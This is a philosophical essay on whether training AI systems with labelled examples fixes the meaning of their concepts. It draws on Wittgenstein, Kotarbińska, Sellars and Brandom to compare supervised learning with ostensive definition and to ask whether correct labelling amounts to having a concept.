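# Does training on labelled examples fix what an AI system's concepts mean?

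## What does a labelled example give a learner, and what does a definition give it?

Two common ways to teach someone a word are to define it ("a vixen is a female fox") and to show them examples, supplying the word each time. Someone who has only the definition can infer that any vixen is a fox and that any female fox is a vixen, without ever having seen a fox. Someone who has only studied a thousand pictures tagged "vixen" knows when to say the word. They may sort new pictures very well and still have no grounds for concluding that a vixen is not male.

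Most current AI systems learn in the second way, or in a way derived from it. Engineers train them on labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the answers the system should give. Long before that, philosophers were arguing about whether examples alone can settle what a word means. The argument now has a practical side. If a system learns to label certain scans "malignant", is that label true of malignant tumours in general, including tumours unlike any in the training scans? Or has the system only learned to produce the label for scans of a familiar kind?

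### Explicit definition

A definition, in the sense used here, is a statement that equates one expression with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) divides such a definition into the term itself ("vixen"), an expression containing the term ("x is a vixen") and the defining expression ("x is a female fox"). The definition provides two rules of inference, which together let a reasoner replace either of the last two expressions with the other wherever it occurs. Suppose, for example, that "x is G" is defined to mean "x is greater than 3 and less than 10". A reasoner told that 7 is G can infer that 7 is less than 10, and one who knows that 7 is between 3 and 10 can infer that 7 is G.

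The traditional theory places two requirements on such a definition. The first, eliminability, is that every sentence containing the new term must have an equivalent without it. For example, "two vixens crossed the road" is equivalent to "two female foxes crossed the road". The second, conservativeness, is that the definition must not let anyone prove a claim in the old vocabulary that they could not prove before, because stipulating what a word means cannot change facts such as the relative sizes of Mercury and Venus.

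A definition can go wrong by leaving a variable unspecified. Suppose "x is G" means "x is greater than y and less than 10", with no value given for y. Then 5 is G if y is 3, but not if y is 7. In any language that contains ordinary arithmetic, this definition implies a contradiction, and in classical logic a contradiction proves every statement, including those about unrelated subjects such as Mercury's size.

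The same two requirements limit what a definition can teach a learner. Because the definition of "vixen" as "female fox" is conservative, it gives the learner no new information about foxes. Because "vixen" is eliminable, a learner can understand it no better than they understand "female" and "fox", and someone who knows neither word learns only how three unknown words are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* (2015) recounts how the British philosopher Michael Dummett encountered this limit. A theory of meaning can specify what a speaker must understand by "aunt" with the expression "sister of a parent". Many other words have no such expression, and Dummett did not spell out what the theory should offer for them instead. Rudolf Carnap's "meaning postulates" are looser than definitions. The postulate that no bachelor is married lets a reasoner infer "not married"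 from "bachelor", but not "bachelor" from "not married".

Introducing a word by pointing, however, can violate both eliminability and conservativeness. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on definitions, a speaker looks at a bush, sees one insect and says, "let the insect on that branch be called 'Charlie'". The branch may hold dozens of insects, the rest too small to see, so the description picks out Charlie only with the help of what the speaker sees. If the old vocabulary had no way to single out that insect, sentences about Charlie have no equivalent in it, and eliminability fails. According to the entry, conservativeness can fail too. A plausible example is that anyone who accepts the naming can conclude that there is an insect on the branch, a fact that a stipulation about words should not establish.

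So pointing can bring in something that no definition can. Bertrand Russell concluded that chains of definitions must end in terms that have only ostensive definitions, or definitions by pointing. According to the entry, nothing in the logic of ostensive definition supports this picture of how people learn language, and Wittgenstein made the decisive criticism of it. The speaker at the bush also already had a lot of language. The announcement was a sentence that used "insect", "branch" and "be called", while a picture with a tag contains no such sentence.

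### Supervised learning

Supervised learning turns labelled pictures into a working classifier. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, calls it the central learning paradigm of modern AI. An engineer starts with a set of pairs (x, y), where x is, say, a picture stored as a grid of numbers and y is its label, "vixen" or "not vixen". The model is a function that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn each x into a probability for each label. A loss function then scores the output against y. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. If the model gives "vixen" a probability of 0.2 for a picture of a vixen, the loss is about 1.61; at 0.9, it is about 0.11.

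Next, an algorithm works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, and shifts all the weights a little in those directions. It repeats this process, called gradient descent, many times over the data. Finally, the engineer tests the model on held-out pairs, which were not used in training, because the aim is right answers on new pictures and a model could get the old ones right by memorising them.

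Rothschild points out that gradient descent scores outputs one example at a time, whereas a Bayesian learner weighs whole hypotheses against the evidence. Each step of gradient descent therefore compares outputs with labels, not a candidate meaning for "vixen" with the correct meaning.

The spelling of a label doesn't affect what the system learns either. In *Lexical Consensus* (2026), artificial agents learn words from Lewis Carroll's nonsense vocabulary ("slithy", "mimsy", "vorpal") purely from pairs of images and labels. The labels serve only as identifiers, and no component processes them as language. The experimenters equate each concept with a set of one or more image categories, so an agent may have to learn that "slithy" covers two different sorts of thing. A fox classifier also treats its labels only as identifiers. Replacing "vixen" with "label 17" throughout its data would leave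 every loss value and every adjustment unchanged. An English speaker knows that "vixen" implies "female", but the label doesn't give the classifier that information.

Labelled examples can also teach words that don't name anything one can point at, such as "most" or "all". In the experiments that *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) discusses, a learner sees a display of coloured shapes with a sentence such as "Gleeb of the squares are red", where "gleeb" stands in for a word of this kind. The learner guesses whether the sentence is true and is told whether the guess was correct. Human participants usually get through only tens of examples, so according to the chapter it is unclear how far they have learned the intended meaning. The chapter's solution is to use neural networks, which can take far more examples. This surely helps, but each label still covers only one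 sentence in one display, and how much additional labels narrow down the meaning depends on how many rival meanings agree with all of them.

### Next-word prediction

A large language model learns from text that nobody has labelled, but its training still uses pairs of inputs and labels. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the phrase "The quick brown fox jumps over" as an example. When the input is "The quick brown fox", the label is "jumps". When the input is one word longer, the label is "over". Every position in every document supplies such a pair. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, which has 32,000 tokens in this example, and training raises the probability of the token that came next. In program code, the list of labels is the input text shifted by one token,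 as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) shows with a small public implementation. The loss is the same negative logarithm as before, summed over positions. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes the whole task as a sequence of classification problems.

This differs from a teacher's correction because the label is whichever token the text happens to contain. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out that the loss does not explicitly penalise wrong tokens. They lose probability only because all the probabilities must add up to 1. A sensible continuation that the writer did not choose therefore loses probability along with the senseless ones.

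Researchers usually call this stage self-supervised pre-training, since the labels require no human effort. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* stresses that it is one of several steps in building a product such as ChatGPT. Supervised fine-tuning, a later step on texts that developers have selected or written, uses the same next-token objective. Rothschild cautions that someone can recast almost any learning problem as a supervised one, so saying that pre-training can be recast this way is a weak claim by itself. On his account, the discovery was that networks could learn from the recast version.

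There is still a large difference between a classifier's label, which goes with a picture, and a language model's, which goes with more text. (*Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026) mixed the two by giving a small text-trained model starting values for words computed from pictures.) Text also contains definitions. "A vixen is a female fox" presumably occurs somewhere in the training data of every large language model, but it arrives as further labelled examples, such as "fox" as the label for "a vixen is a female". A reader may use the sentence in both directions, but the loss rewards only predicting what comes next. Only experiments can show whether a model nonetheless comes to use such sentences as definitions.

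### Truth, assertibility and the training distribution

The extension of a word is everything the word is true of. The extension of "vixen" is every female fox, including those that lived and died unobserved, and any data set holds a small sample of it. The truth condition of a sentence is how the world must be for the sentence to be true, whether or not anyone can tell. A stock example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion*, is the claim that there was an even number of cats in London at noon on 12 June 1586. A realist about the past takes the claim to be true or false, though no evidence could now decide it. A sentence's assertibility condition is the circumstances in which a speaker is entitled to assert it, and nobody today meets that condition for the claim about the cats.

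In everyday speech, too, an assertion can be justified but false. The American philosopher Robert Brandom (1976), in *Truth and Assertibility*, observed that the regularities a speaker learns to follow cannot require every assertion to be true, because then only infallible speakers could learn the language. There will also be truths that no speaker is entitled to assert. The same applies to the people who label data. Someone who tags a photograph "vixen" relies on the available evidence and is sometimes wrong, and the model trains on the tag even then.

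Brandom also showed that the difference appears when sentences are embedded in conditionals. Dummett had proposed that "I am going to marry Jane" and "I intend to marry Jane" are assertible in the same circumstances and differ only in what makes them true. Brandom objected that a respected prophecy might justify the first without the second, so he replaced the second with "I foresee that I will marry Jane", stipulating that "foresee" covers any grounds one could have for saying "I will marry Jane". Those two sentences are assertible in the same circumstances. But "If I will marry Jane, then I will no longer be a bachelor" is trivial, while "If I foresee that I will marry Jane ..." holds only if the speaker's foresight is good. A learner trained only on when to assert the two short sentences would get identical labels for both and have nothing to learn the difference from.

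Some philosophers deny that a learner needs truth conditions in the realist's sense. Crispin Wright's *Anti-Realist Semantics* (1982) sets out the view that understanding a statement is a practical skill of telling cases apart. On this view, knowing a statement's assertibility conditions always counts as such a skill, while knowing its truth conditions does so at most sometimes. Training on labels would then have the right target, at least for simple sentences, whereas on the realist's view its target is only a substitute for truth conditions.

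How good a stand-in it is depends partly on where the examples come from. Engineers treat a data set as a sample from a probability distribution, a source that yields some kinds of input more often than others. New inputs from the same source are called in distribution, while inputs from a different range or in a different mix are called out of distribution. The change is called a distribution shift. Held-out data normally come from the same pool as the training data, so a held-out score estimates accuracy only for that pool.

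Suppose that photographers mostly recognise vixens by their cubs, so that 95 of every 100 vixen pictures in the pool show cubs and no picture of a male does. A model that outputs "vixen" exactly when there are cubs in the frame will get 95% of the vixens and all of the males right on held-out pictures. On pictures from a winter survey, with no cubs about, it will miss every vixen. The extension of "vixen" is the same in both seasons, and so is the model. (Sometimes the correct label itself changes, as when astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006, but that is a change in the word's use and calls for new labels.)

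### Three questions about a trained system

Held-out tests show whether the system gives the right word for inputs like those it was trained on. Tests on shifted inputs can show this for other kinds of input, but only the kinds someone has thought to test.

A learner that applies a word correctly may still draw the wrong inferences from it. The philosopher Diego Marconi divides a speaker's command of a word into a referential part, used in naming things and applying the word, and an inferential part, used in reasoning with it. A zoologist who knows manatees mainly from books may be able to infer far more from the word "manatee" than someone who has spent a lifetime among the animals and recognises them more quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on word meaning reports that brain damage can impair either ability and leave the other intact.

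It is not obvious that any ability of a speaker's is enough to settle what a word is true of. Hilary Putnam argued that "water" applies to whatever is the same substance as the liquid in our rivers and lakes, and that this was already so before chemistry, when nobody could have told water from a perfect lookalike. Noam Chomsky objected that people readily call some liquids water that contain less H2O than tea does, so their use of the word does not seem to follow chemical structure. If Putnam is right, two speakers could match in all their naming and reasoning while their words were true of different things. An AI system could then pass every test of naming and reasoning without that settling what its words are true of.

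## Is training on labelled examples a way of defining a word?

Russell's claim that every chain of definitions ends in pointing suggests that supervised learning could be described as defining words by pointing. Each picture tagged "vixen" would be one such definition, and a training set would contain thousands of them. Ludwig Wittgenstein's objections to Russell's claim also bear on this description, because he distinguished defining a word by pointing from training someone to say it.

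### Augustine's picture

Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, opens with Augustine's account of how he learned to speak. As a child, Augustine watched his elders name an object and move towards it, and he grasped that the sound was what they called the thing. After hearing many words in their places in sentences he worked out what they stood for, and then used them to express his own wishes. Wittgenstein found a general picture of language in this passage: words name objects, sentences combine names, and the meaning of a word is the object it stands for. (The name of Bylinina's Augustinian BabyLM presumably alludes to it.)

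The picture suits "table" and "bread" better than "five". In Wittgenstein's counterexample, a shopkeeper receives a slip marked "five red apples". He opens the drawer marked "apples", finds "red" on a chart next to a colour sample, and recites the numbers up to five, taking out one apple of that colour for each number. He does something different with each word, and he never needs an object that "five" names.

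Russell gave pointing a larger role. In *Human Knowledge* (1948) he held that the terms of an empirical science depend on terms defined ostensively in perception. His example was someone who knows no French and is shipwrecked in Normandy. The castaway points at some bread with a questioning look, hears a farmer say "pain", and concludes, at least provisionally, that this is the French for "bread". The philosopher C. H. Whiteley, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes alongside Russell, took it as a premise that people learn most of their elementary vocabulary from ostensive definitions.

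But the castaway already speaks a language, and knows that foods have names and that a farmer might supply one. Wittgenstein thought Augustine had described the infant similarly, as if he had come to a foreign country already speaking another language. Valeri (2025), in *Bring Me an Apple!*, points out that Augustine's infant perceives, understands and draws inferences before he can say a word.

### Ostensive teaching

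Wittgenstein imagined a builder who calls out "block", "pillar", "slab" or "beam", and an assistant who brings the stone. He supposed that this was the whole language of a tribe, whose children learn it partly from a teacher who points at a slab and says "slab". He called this ostensive teaching rather than ostensive definition because the child cannot yet ask what anything is called.

Ostensive teaching, or teaching a word by pointing, may well lead a child to associate the word "slab" with the shape, but what the child understands by the word also depends on the rest of the training, such as fetching the stone when someone calls for it. Wittgenstein argued that the same pointing with different training would have produced a quite different understanding. He compared this to a lever that is a brake lever only when it is connected to the rest of the brake.

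The comparison carries over to classifiers. Suppose an engineer trains a network to output "ripe" for some pictures of tomatoes and "unripe" for others. One farm connects it to a robot that picks the ripe tomatoes for today's market. Another farm ships its fruit a long way, so its robot picks the unripe ones. The two networks have the same weights and training pictures, but the label "ripe" makes the first robot pick a tomato and the second leave it.

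Wittgenstein's German word for this kind of training is *Abrichtung*, which, as Valeri notes, is an ordinary word for training animals. It works by example, reward and punishment, and it relies on the trainee's reactions rather than on understanding. A child will look where a finger points, for instance, while a cat will look at the finger. The same training can also leave two pupils reacting differently. One of Wittgenstein's pupils, told to keep adding 2, reaches 1000 and continues 1004, 1008, 1012, convinced that this is what the teacher wanted. (Saul Kripke later developed a sceptical argument about rules from cases like this.)

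### Ostensive definition

An ostensive definition, unlike ostensive teaching, is an explanation, and the hearer can misunderstand it. Someone points to two nuts and says, "That is called 'two'." Wittgenstein considered this definition perfectly exact, but the hearer may think that "two" is the name of this group of nuts. A hearer could also mistake a person's name for the word for a colour or a point of the compass. The speaker can prevent some of these mistakes by saying "This number is called 'two'", which tells the hearer what kind of word "two" is. But the hearer must already understand "number" for this to help, and explaining "number" takes more words, which may themselves need explaining.

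Wittgenstein thought ostensive definitions can work when the hearer already knows what kind of thing is being explained. If a hearer knows that someone is explaining a colour word, "That is called 'sepia'" will help them understand it. "This is the king" explains the use of a chess piece only to someone who already knows what a piece in a game is. They may have learned that by watching simpler board games, without learning any rules in words. In *Wittgenstein on naming and ostensive definition*, Speaks (2007) states the general moral that naming presupposes too much ability with language to be the foundation of that ability.

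McBride (1972), in *The Later Wittgenstein's Conception of Teaching*, treats "that colour is called..." as a distinct teaching operation between naming and explaining, because it gives a name and also uses explanatory words. A bare label on a picture has no explanatory words.

Wittgenstein considered the objection that the learner needs no language and only has to guess whether the speaker is pointing to the shape, the colour or the number. He asked what pointing to a colour consists in. People attend to blue when they mix paint to match the sky, look for a blue book or learn what a blue signal light means, and they don't do the same thing each time. Sharing the speaker's experience wouldn't settle how to take the definition either. A hearer could watch the speaker's eyes follow the outline of a circle, feel everything the speaker feels and still use "circle" differently, and for Wittgenstein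 it is this use that shows how the hearer took the definition.

Infant research supports part of the objection. In *Basic Concepts*, Walentukiewicz (2019) reviews experiments in which babies of three or four months formed separate categories for cats and dogs, and for chairs and couches. So a learner can sort things into categories before having words for them. This is compatible with Wittgenstein's view that the learner must already know something "or be able to do" something. But a baby who can tell cats from dogs must still learn that "cat" is a word for a kind of animal, not the family pet's name.

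### Kotarbińska's schema

The Polish logician Janina Kotarbińska worked out exactly what an ostensive definition leaves to the hearer. According to *On Ostensive Definitions* (1959), its proper form is roughly this:

For every x, x is N if and only if, in respect R and to degree D, x is like A, B, ... and not like K, L, ...

Here N is the new word, A and B are samples, and K and L are counter-samples. The speaker supplies the samples but gives no values for R and D. The faulty definition of "G" in the previous section had the same gap, since it used "greater than y" without giving a value for y. In Kotarbińska's account, however, the gap is normal, and the hearer has to fill it.

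Suppose a teacher explains the word "sepia" by showing two sepia squares as samples and a green circle as a counter-sample. The word could refer to their colour or their shape. Adding a sepia circle to the samples rules out shape, but if all the sepia pieces are card and the green one is plastic, the word could still mean "made of card".

Even after the hearer has settled on colour, it remains open how similar a shade must be to the original sample to count as sepia. Suppose that, on a scale of shades, one shade 4 steps from the original is also a sample of sepia, and another 10 steps away is a counter-sample. Then every shade within 4 steps is sepia, and no shade beyond 10 steps is, because it is even less similar to the original than the counter-sample. The shades in between remain undecided. More examples can narrow that gap, but only if the hearer is comparing the shades in the right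 respect.

Instructions can help show which quality of an example is meant. *On Ostensive Definitions* observes that "Smell it" excludes every quality except smells, whereas "Touch it" excludes less, since touch reveals temperature, shape and texture. Storing examples as pictures similarly excludes smell and temperature, but the label could still refer to colour, shape, background, lighting or some habit of the photographers.

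Walentukiewicz describes a fuller form, the ostensive-inductive definition, which combines several statements of the form "This is N" with a rule covering objects not yet shown. A training set provides only the statements. The trained network is in a sense the rule, since it gives an output for any picture, but the engineer did not state this rule. The network arrived at it during training, just as Kotarbińska's hearer has to arrive at values for R and D. Two networks could fit every example and still give different outputs for the next picture.

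### What a weight update leaves out

In his reading of Wittgenstein, the British philosopher Peter Hacker treats an ostensive definition as a rule for replacing a word with a gesture, a sample and the word "this", rather than as an explicit definition with pieces missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Wittgenstein's positive views on ostensive definition elusive and refers readers to Hacker for an interpretation. Someone who accepts "This colour is sepia", said of a patch on a chart, can replace "The curtains are sepia" with "The curtains are this colour" while pointing at the patch, and can also make the reverse replacement.

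The patch then serves as a standard of correctness. People check the curtains against it, and while they do, they don't ask whether the patch itself is sepia. This fits Wittgenstein's remark that it is most natural to count colour samples among the instruments of language. It also makes defining by pointing more like explicit definition, because if samples and gestures belong to the language, anyone with the chart can say everything they need to about the curtains without the word "sepia".

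A step of gradient descent provides no such rule. Suppose a network gives "sepia" a probability of 0.20 for a picture of a brown patch, and an update raises this to 0.23. The update doesn't specify that "sepia" is a colour word or allow anything to be substituted for it. It also doesn't leave the network with a sample to consult, because the picture has affected the weights but is normally not available to the network when it labels the next one.

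Wittgenstein, in the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated in the 1930s, described two ways of looking at teaching a word by examples. A teacher repeatedly points to yellow patches and says "yellow", and the pupil later picks a yellow ball from a bag when told to. On the first view, the teaching is a drill that causes the later behaviour, like wiring a switch to a bulb. On the second, it gives the pupil a rule, such as a colour chart, which the pupil uses in obeying the order.

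Behaviour that agrees with a rule does not show that the rule played this second part. Suppose a pupil writes 1, 4, 9, 16 under 1, 2, 3, 4. This agrees with squaring, but also with n² + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4), which gives 49 for 5, where squaring gives 25. Wittgenstein said that if the pupil wrote down the formula for squaring and worked from it, that rule was involved in a sense that no other rule was.

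Weight updates fit the description of a drill. One sign of this is that once the weights are in place, how they were trained makes no difference. An engineer can copy them to a second computer that has never processed a training picture, and it will label new pictures identically. Wittgenstein similarly said that a person could conceivably understand and obey orders without having been taught the language. When teaching works only as a cause, another cause could in principle have produced the same result.

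He also distinguished causes from reasons. Someone who has painted a red patch on request can give a reason for the choice of colour by pointing to the sample that the teacher called "red". If they say instead that the teaching has made this colour come to mind whenever they hear "red", they have given a cause. An engineer who explains a classifier's output by describing its training also gives a cause, and the classifier has no sample to cite as a reason.

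Engineers look for mislabelled pictures and correct them, so they treat labels as claims about the pictures, which may be false by a standard the engineers already have. A defining sample in Hacker's sense is different, because the sample that defines "sepia" cannot be a mistaken sample of sepia. In training, the loss function scores every output against its label, whether or not the label is correct. Each label therefore sets the target for one output, but the people who check the labels supply the standard for the word.

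The engineer's choice of outputs can make up for some of what is missing. If the only possible labels are "sepia", "ochre" and "umber", and raising the probability of one lowers the combined probability of the others, the design partly serves the same purpose as the words "this colour is called...". But the network may still separate the three by texture if each colour in the training pictures has its own texture.

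The comparison shows that the update is not itself a definition, whatever abilities many such updates produce. It doesn't prove that a drilled learner understands nothing. Wittgenstein himself asked whether someone who acts on the call "Slab!" in the right way doesn't understand it. People who learned chess from a rulebook may play without consulting the rules, and others learn the game without being given any rules in words. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars later gave an account of how such learning could lead to genuine language.

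### Is supervised learning ostension par excellence?

Demichelis (2024), by contrast, argues in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* that showing a machine a succession of objects and assigning them labels is an ostensive approach "par excellence". In Demichelis's view, people also show the machine what they mean in reinforcement learning, where they correct its answers, and in unsupervised learning, where it looks for categories in unlabelled data that people have structured.

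This is largely right as a description of ostensive teaching with labelled data. Engineers turned to examples partly because they could not write down usable rules for recognising a cat, and a network trained on examples need not contain any such rule in a form people can read. But Demichelis does not separate ostensive teaching from ostensive definition, and some of the argument depends on ostensive definition. Unsupervised learning fits particularly poorly, because a system that groups unlabelled pictures is given no word and so cannot have been given a word's definition.

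Demichelis also compares the network to the linguist in W. V. Quine's thought experiment, who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing to a rabbit and must work out what the word refers to. On this comparison, a network whose training pictures always show wolves in snow might go on believing that the snow is called "wolf". However, the linguist knows roughly what a word is and can state rival translations in English, while the network only has weights that lower the loss when they respond to snow. Saying that the network has a belief about what people call the snow assumes that it already has a language in which to ask the question, as Augustine assumed of the infant. Demichelis explicitly declines to say that the machine understands, and the case for calling supervised learning ostensive doesn't depend on the comparison with the linguist.

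### A definition in the prompt

A model pretrained on both text and images is a harder case. A user can put a picture of a brown patch in the prompt with the sentence "This colour is called sepia", then ask which of several other pictures show something sepia. The model's weights don't change. Has the user given the model an ostensive definition?

This case has several things that a weight update lacks. The sentence includes the word "colour", from which a suitably prepared hearer can learn what kind of word "sepia" is. The sample also stays in the input while the model answers, like the chart in the shopkeeper's shop. If the model computes its answer from the patch and the sentence, this looks like Wittgenstein's case of a rule that forms part of the process. The definition is lost when the conversation ends, but that would not matter, since the shopkeeper too might be helpless without his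 chart.

The presence of the sample doesn't prove that the model uses it, though. "Sepia" is common enough that it probably appeared in the model's training data, so the model might pick the right pictures without a patch in the prompt. A better test would use an invented word, such as Wittgenstein's "tove", which he explained by pointing to a pencil and saying "this is tove". He noted that a hearer could take it to mean "pencil", "round", "wood", "one" or "hard".

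Suppose the prompt shows a green wooden pencil with the sentence "This colour is called tove". The model should apply "tove" to a green china cup and not to a yellow wooden pencil. If the user keeps the picture but changes the sentence to "This material is called tove", the model should accept the yellow pencil and reject the cup. If the user then changes "material" back to "colour" and shows a blue pencil instead, the model should apply "tove" to blue things. A model that passes only the first test might be matching pictures by overall appearance, but one that passes all three is at least responding to both the category named in the sentence and the sample shown.

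Wittgenstein's precondition is that the learner already knows the word's role, which requires more than correct matching. So the tests should also include inferences, such as whether a model told that "tove" is a colour word can conclude that a surface cannot be tove and red all over, or that a sound cannot literally be tove. They should also check whether the model can ask a sensible question when someone says only "This is tove", because Wittgenstein held that only someone who already knows how to do something with a name can meaningfully ask for it.

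A sceptic can object that even these answers might come from patterns in text. The model was trained on many sentences with colour words, so it can continue "tove" sentences the way people continue "green" sentences. People also use colour words outside conversation, as when they mix paint or obey a signal, and a model that only produces text takes part in few of these activities. Asking the model to explain its choice won't settle the matter. If it answers that the cup matches the sample, this may be what Wittgenstein called a justification *post hoc*, which cites the sample correctly but doesn't describe how the speaker reached the answer.

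A defender can reply that Wittgenstein did not think using a word required a hidden act of understanding. On his account, "interpreting" a definition is not a process that accompanies hearing it. He would also have trouble objecting that the model's grasp of "colour" came from training, because he thought children's did too. Valeri quotes his remark that "any explanation has its foundation in training". Pretraining might then prepare a model for the prompt as years of watching board games prepare a person to understand "This is the king".

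This defence seems right about what would count as evidence. If a model passes the tests with changed samples and changed kinds of word, and also draws the inferences, there is a good case that the prompt worked as an ostensive definition. The sceptic's remaining doubt is about the word "colour", which the definition of "tove" takes for granted and which the model learned mainly by predicting text.

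## Does a system that applies a label correctly have the concept?

Sellars (1954) argued in *Some Reflections on Language Games* that nobody could learn a first language by learning to obey its rules. Speakers can use words correctly or incorrectly, so a language seems to have rules, and learning it seems to mean learning to obey them. But a rule such as "Call only orange things 'orange'" is a sentence about the word "orange". To obey it, a learner must already understand a language for talking about words, which Sellars called a metalanguage. If learning a language means learning to obey its rules, the learner must have learned the metalanguage by obeying rules in yet another language, and so on without end.

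### Pattern-governed behaviour

One solution is to say that learners only have to conform to the rules, which means doing what the rules require whether or not they have them in mind. Sellars thought conforming was not enough. Someone who pushes chess pieces around at random isn't playing chess, even if they happen to make three legal moves.

Sellars's own solution lies between obeying a rule and merely conforming to it. When a honeybee returns from a field of clover, it directs other bees there with a dance of turns and wiggles. The bee has no plan of the dance in mind, but each wiggle fits the dance because natural selection favoured movements that fitted the pattern. Sellars held that learning can shape an individual's behaviour in the same way, and he called the result pattern-governed behaviour. He defined it in 1974, in a passage quoted in Auerbach's *Sellars on Following a Rule*, as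 behaviour that shows a pattern because the tendency to produce it "has been selectively reinforced" and the tendency to depart from it extinguished, not because anyone intends the pattern.

Gradient descent fits this definition well, since it reinforces correct labels without giving the network any statement of a rule. On Sellars's account, children also start by drill, so learning this way doesn't by itself disqualify a network from having the concept.

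A rule can also apply to something that cannot obey it. Gauker (2025), in *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*, notes that Sellars took the rules of language to specify how things ought to be, not what the learner ought to do. For example, a clock ought to strike on the hour. It can't obey that rule, but its owner can complain when it strikes late, and a clockmaker can repair it. Engineers make a similar repair when they retrain a classifier that mislabels foxes.

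### Entry, move and departure

Sellars divided the steps that speakers learn into three kinds. A speaker who sees an orange pencil and says "This is orange" makes a language-entry transition, a learned step from a non-linguistic stimulus to an assertion. Going from "This is orange" to "This is coloured" is a move within the language. A speaker who says "I'll take the orange one" and picks up the pencil makes a language-departure transition, from words to action. For Sellars, the meaning of "orange" is its role in the language, and all the steps that involve the word together define that role.

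According to Gauker, Sellars at first denied that anyone could make an entry or a departure by obeying a rule, though he later described all three kinds of step as rule-governed. Entries show why he denied it. To obey "Say 'orange' when you see something orange", a learner would first have to recognise the thing as orange, and so would already need the concept the rule was meant to teach.

An ordinary image classifier has learned only entry transitions. Its training rewards it for responding "orange" to certain pictures, but doesn't cover any step from "orange" to another sentence.

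### Labelling and describing

Brandom thinks that a learner with only entry transitions can label things but cannot describe them. In *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science* (2008), he points out that anything that responds differently to different things classifies them in the broadest sense. Iron, for example, classifies its surroundings by rusting in some and not in others. We don't credit iron with concepts, so having a concept must take more than responding differently to different things.

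Suppose someone has a wand with a light on its handle, and knows only that the light goes on when the wand points at something "grivey". By trying it out, they learn that doorknobs and cats are grivey, while microphones, window shades and dogs are not. They can now apply the word reliably, perhaps infallibly. But they have no idea what they have learned about cats, because they know of nothing that follows from being grivey.

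To explain what mere labelling lacks, Brandom draws on Sellars, who wrote that words describe objects, rather than merely label them, only because the words locate the objects "in a space of implications". Someone clearing out an attic might find a red, yellow or green sticker on every box. At first they learn only that boxes with the same colour have something in common. Then they learn that the owner put red stickers on boxes to throw out, green on boxes to keep and yellow on boxes that need more sorting. The stickers now describe the boxes to that person, although nobody has changed them.

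Brandom describes a parrot that squawks "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot doesn't know that red things are coloured or that they can't be green all over, so on his view it isn't applying the concept *red*. The same argument applies to a network that outputs "red" for the same things. The network learned its responses, but Brandom holds that learning to apply a label isn't enough to have the concept.

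The sticker example also suggests that a label can describe something for one party but not for another. A radiologist who reads "malignant" on a screen may order a biopsy, postpone the patient's other operation and rule out a simple cyst. The word is then a description for the hospital's staff, even if the classifier can only produce it. So the staff can learn a great deal from an output without having to assume that the classifier has the concept.

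The tomato-picking robots of the previous section are a harder case, because Brandom counts practical consequences, such as throwing out a box, and "ripe" makes one of the robots pick the tomato. The preface to his Dewey Lectures, *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (Brandom, 2018), gives a more demanding account, in which understanding a claim means knowing what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle them to it and what is incompatible with it. The robot's arm moves when the label appears, much as the heating comes on when a thermostat registers cold. The robot doesn't withdraw the label when a second camera shows that the other side of the tomato is green. Engineers could add such a check, and then many more, but it isn't clear how many it would take before the label gave the robot a reason to pick the tomato rather than just causing it to.

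Brandom lets anyone count labels as concepts, so as to include animals, infants or some computer programs, as long as they don't assume that having such a concept brings with it the consequences of a descriptive one. An engineer may therefore say that a network has the concept of a tumour because it labels 98% of scans correctly, but can't assume from this that the network has learned anything about what tumours do.

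### Circumstances and consequences

The argument relies on a requirement that Brandom takes from Dummett. An expression with conceptual content must have both circumstances in which it is appropriate to apply it and appropriate consequences of applying it. Brandom calls the circumstances upstream and the consequences downstream. A theory of meaning that covers only one will miss differences in the other.

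He illustrates this with a variant of the marriage example from the first section, comparing "I will write a book about Hegel" with "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel". The two sentences have the same assertibility conditions but different truth conditions, because the second is only about the speaker's present aspiration. If lightning kills the speaker a minute later, the first was false, but the second may still have been true.

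In the marriage example, Brandom showed the difference by putting each sentence into a conditional. Here he uses what follows from each sentence on its own. It follows from "I will write a book about Hegel" that lightning is not about to strike the speaker, and this doesn't follow in the same way from "I foresee that I will". So to tell the two apart, a learner needs to learn which conclusions speakers draw from each, but it doesn't need access to unobservable truth conditions.

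Brandom also thinks that a concept can do without entry transitions. Physicists apply "quark" only as the conclusion of an inference, and he says the same of "gene". On his view, a word can therefore describe things even if nobody can apply it on sight, but only if something follows from applying it.

A system could also learn the consequences by drill. Sellars's moves within language are pattern-governed too, so engineers could train a network on pairs such as "This is red" and "This is coloured". Later sections cover language models and the experiments on whether they infer from what they were taught. But even an ordinary classifier may already have a few consequences built into its outputs.

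### Mutually exclusive labels

Most classifiers that choose one label from a list end with a function called softmax. The network computes a score for each label. Softmax raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total. Scores of 2 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "horse" become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a slightly different picture raises the score for "cat" to 3 and leaves the others unchanged, the probability of "dog" drops to about 0.26, even though its score is still 2.

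With softmax, a high probability for one label forces a low probability for every other label on the list. When the labels are "dog" and "cat", this looks rather like knowing that a dog can't be a cat. But the same happens if an engineer lists "dog" and "pet", although a pet dog is both. The exclusion comes from the output format, and it is correct only if the engineer has chosen labels that exclude one another.

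The classifier also computes all its probabilities from the picture and never derives one label from another. If a zookeeper calls to say that the animal in a crate is a dog, anyone who has the concept can conclude without looking that it isn't a cat. The classifier has no input for the keeper's message, so it can't use "dog" as a premise.

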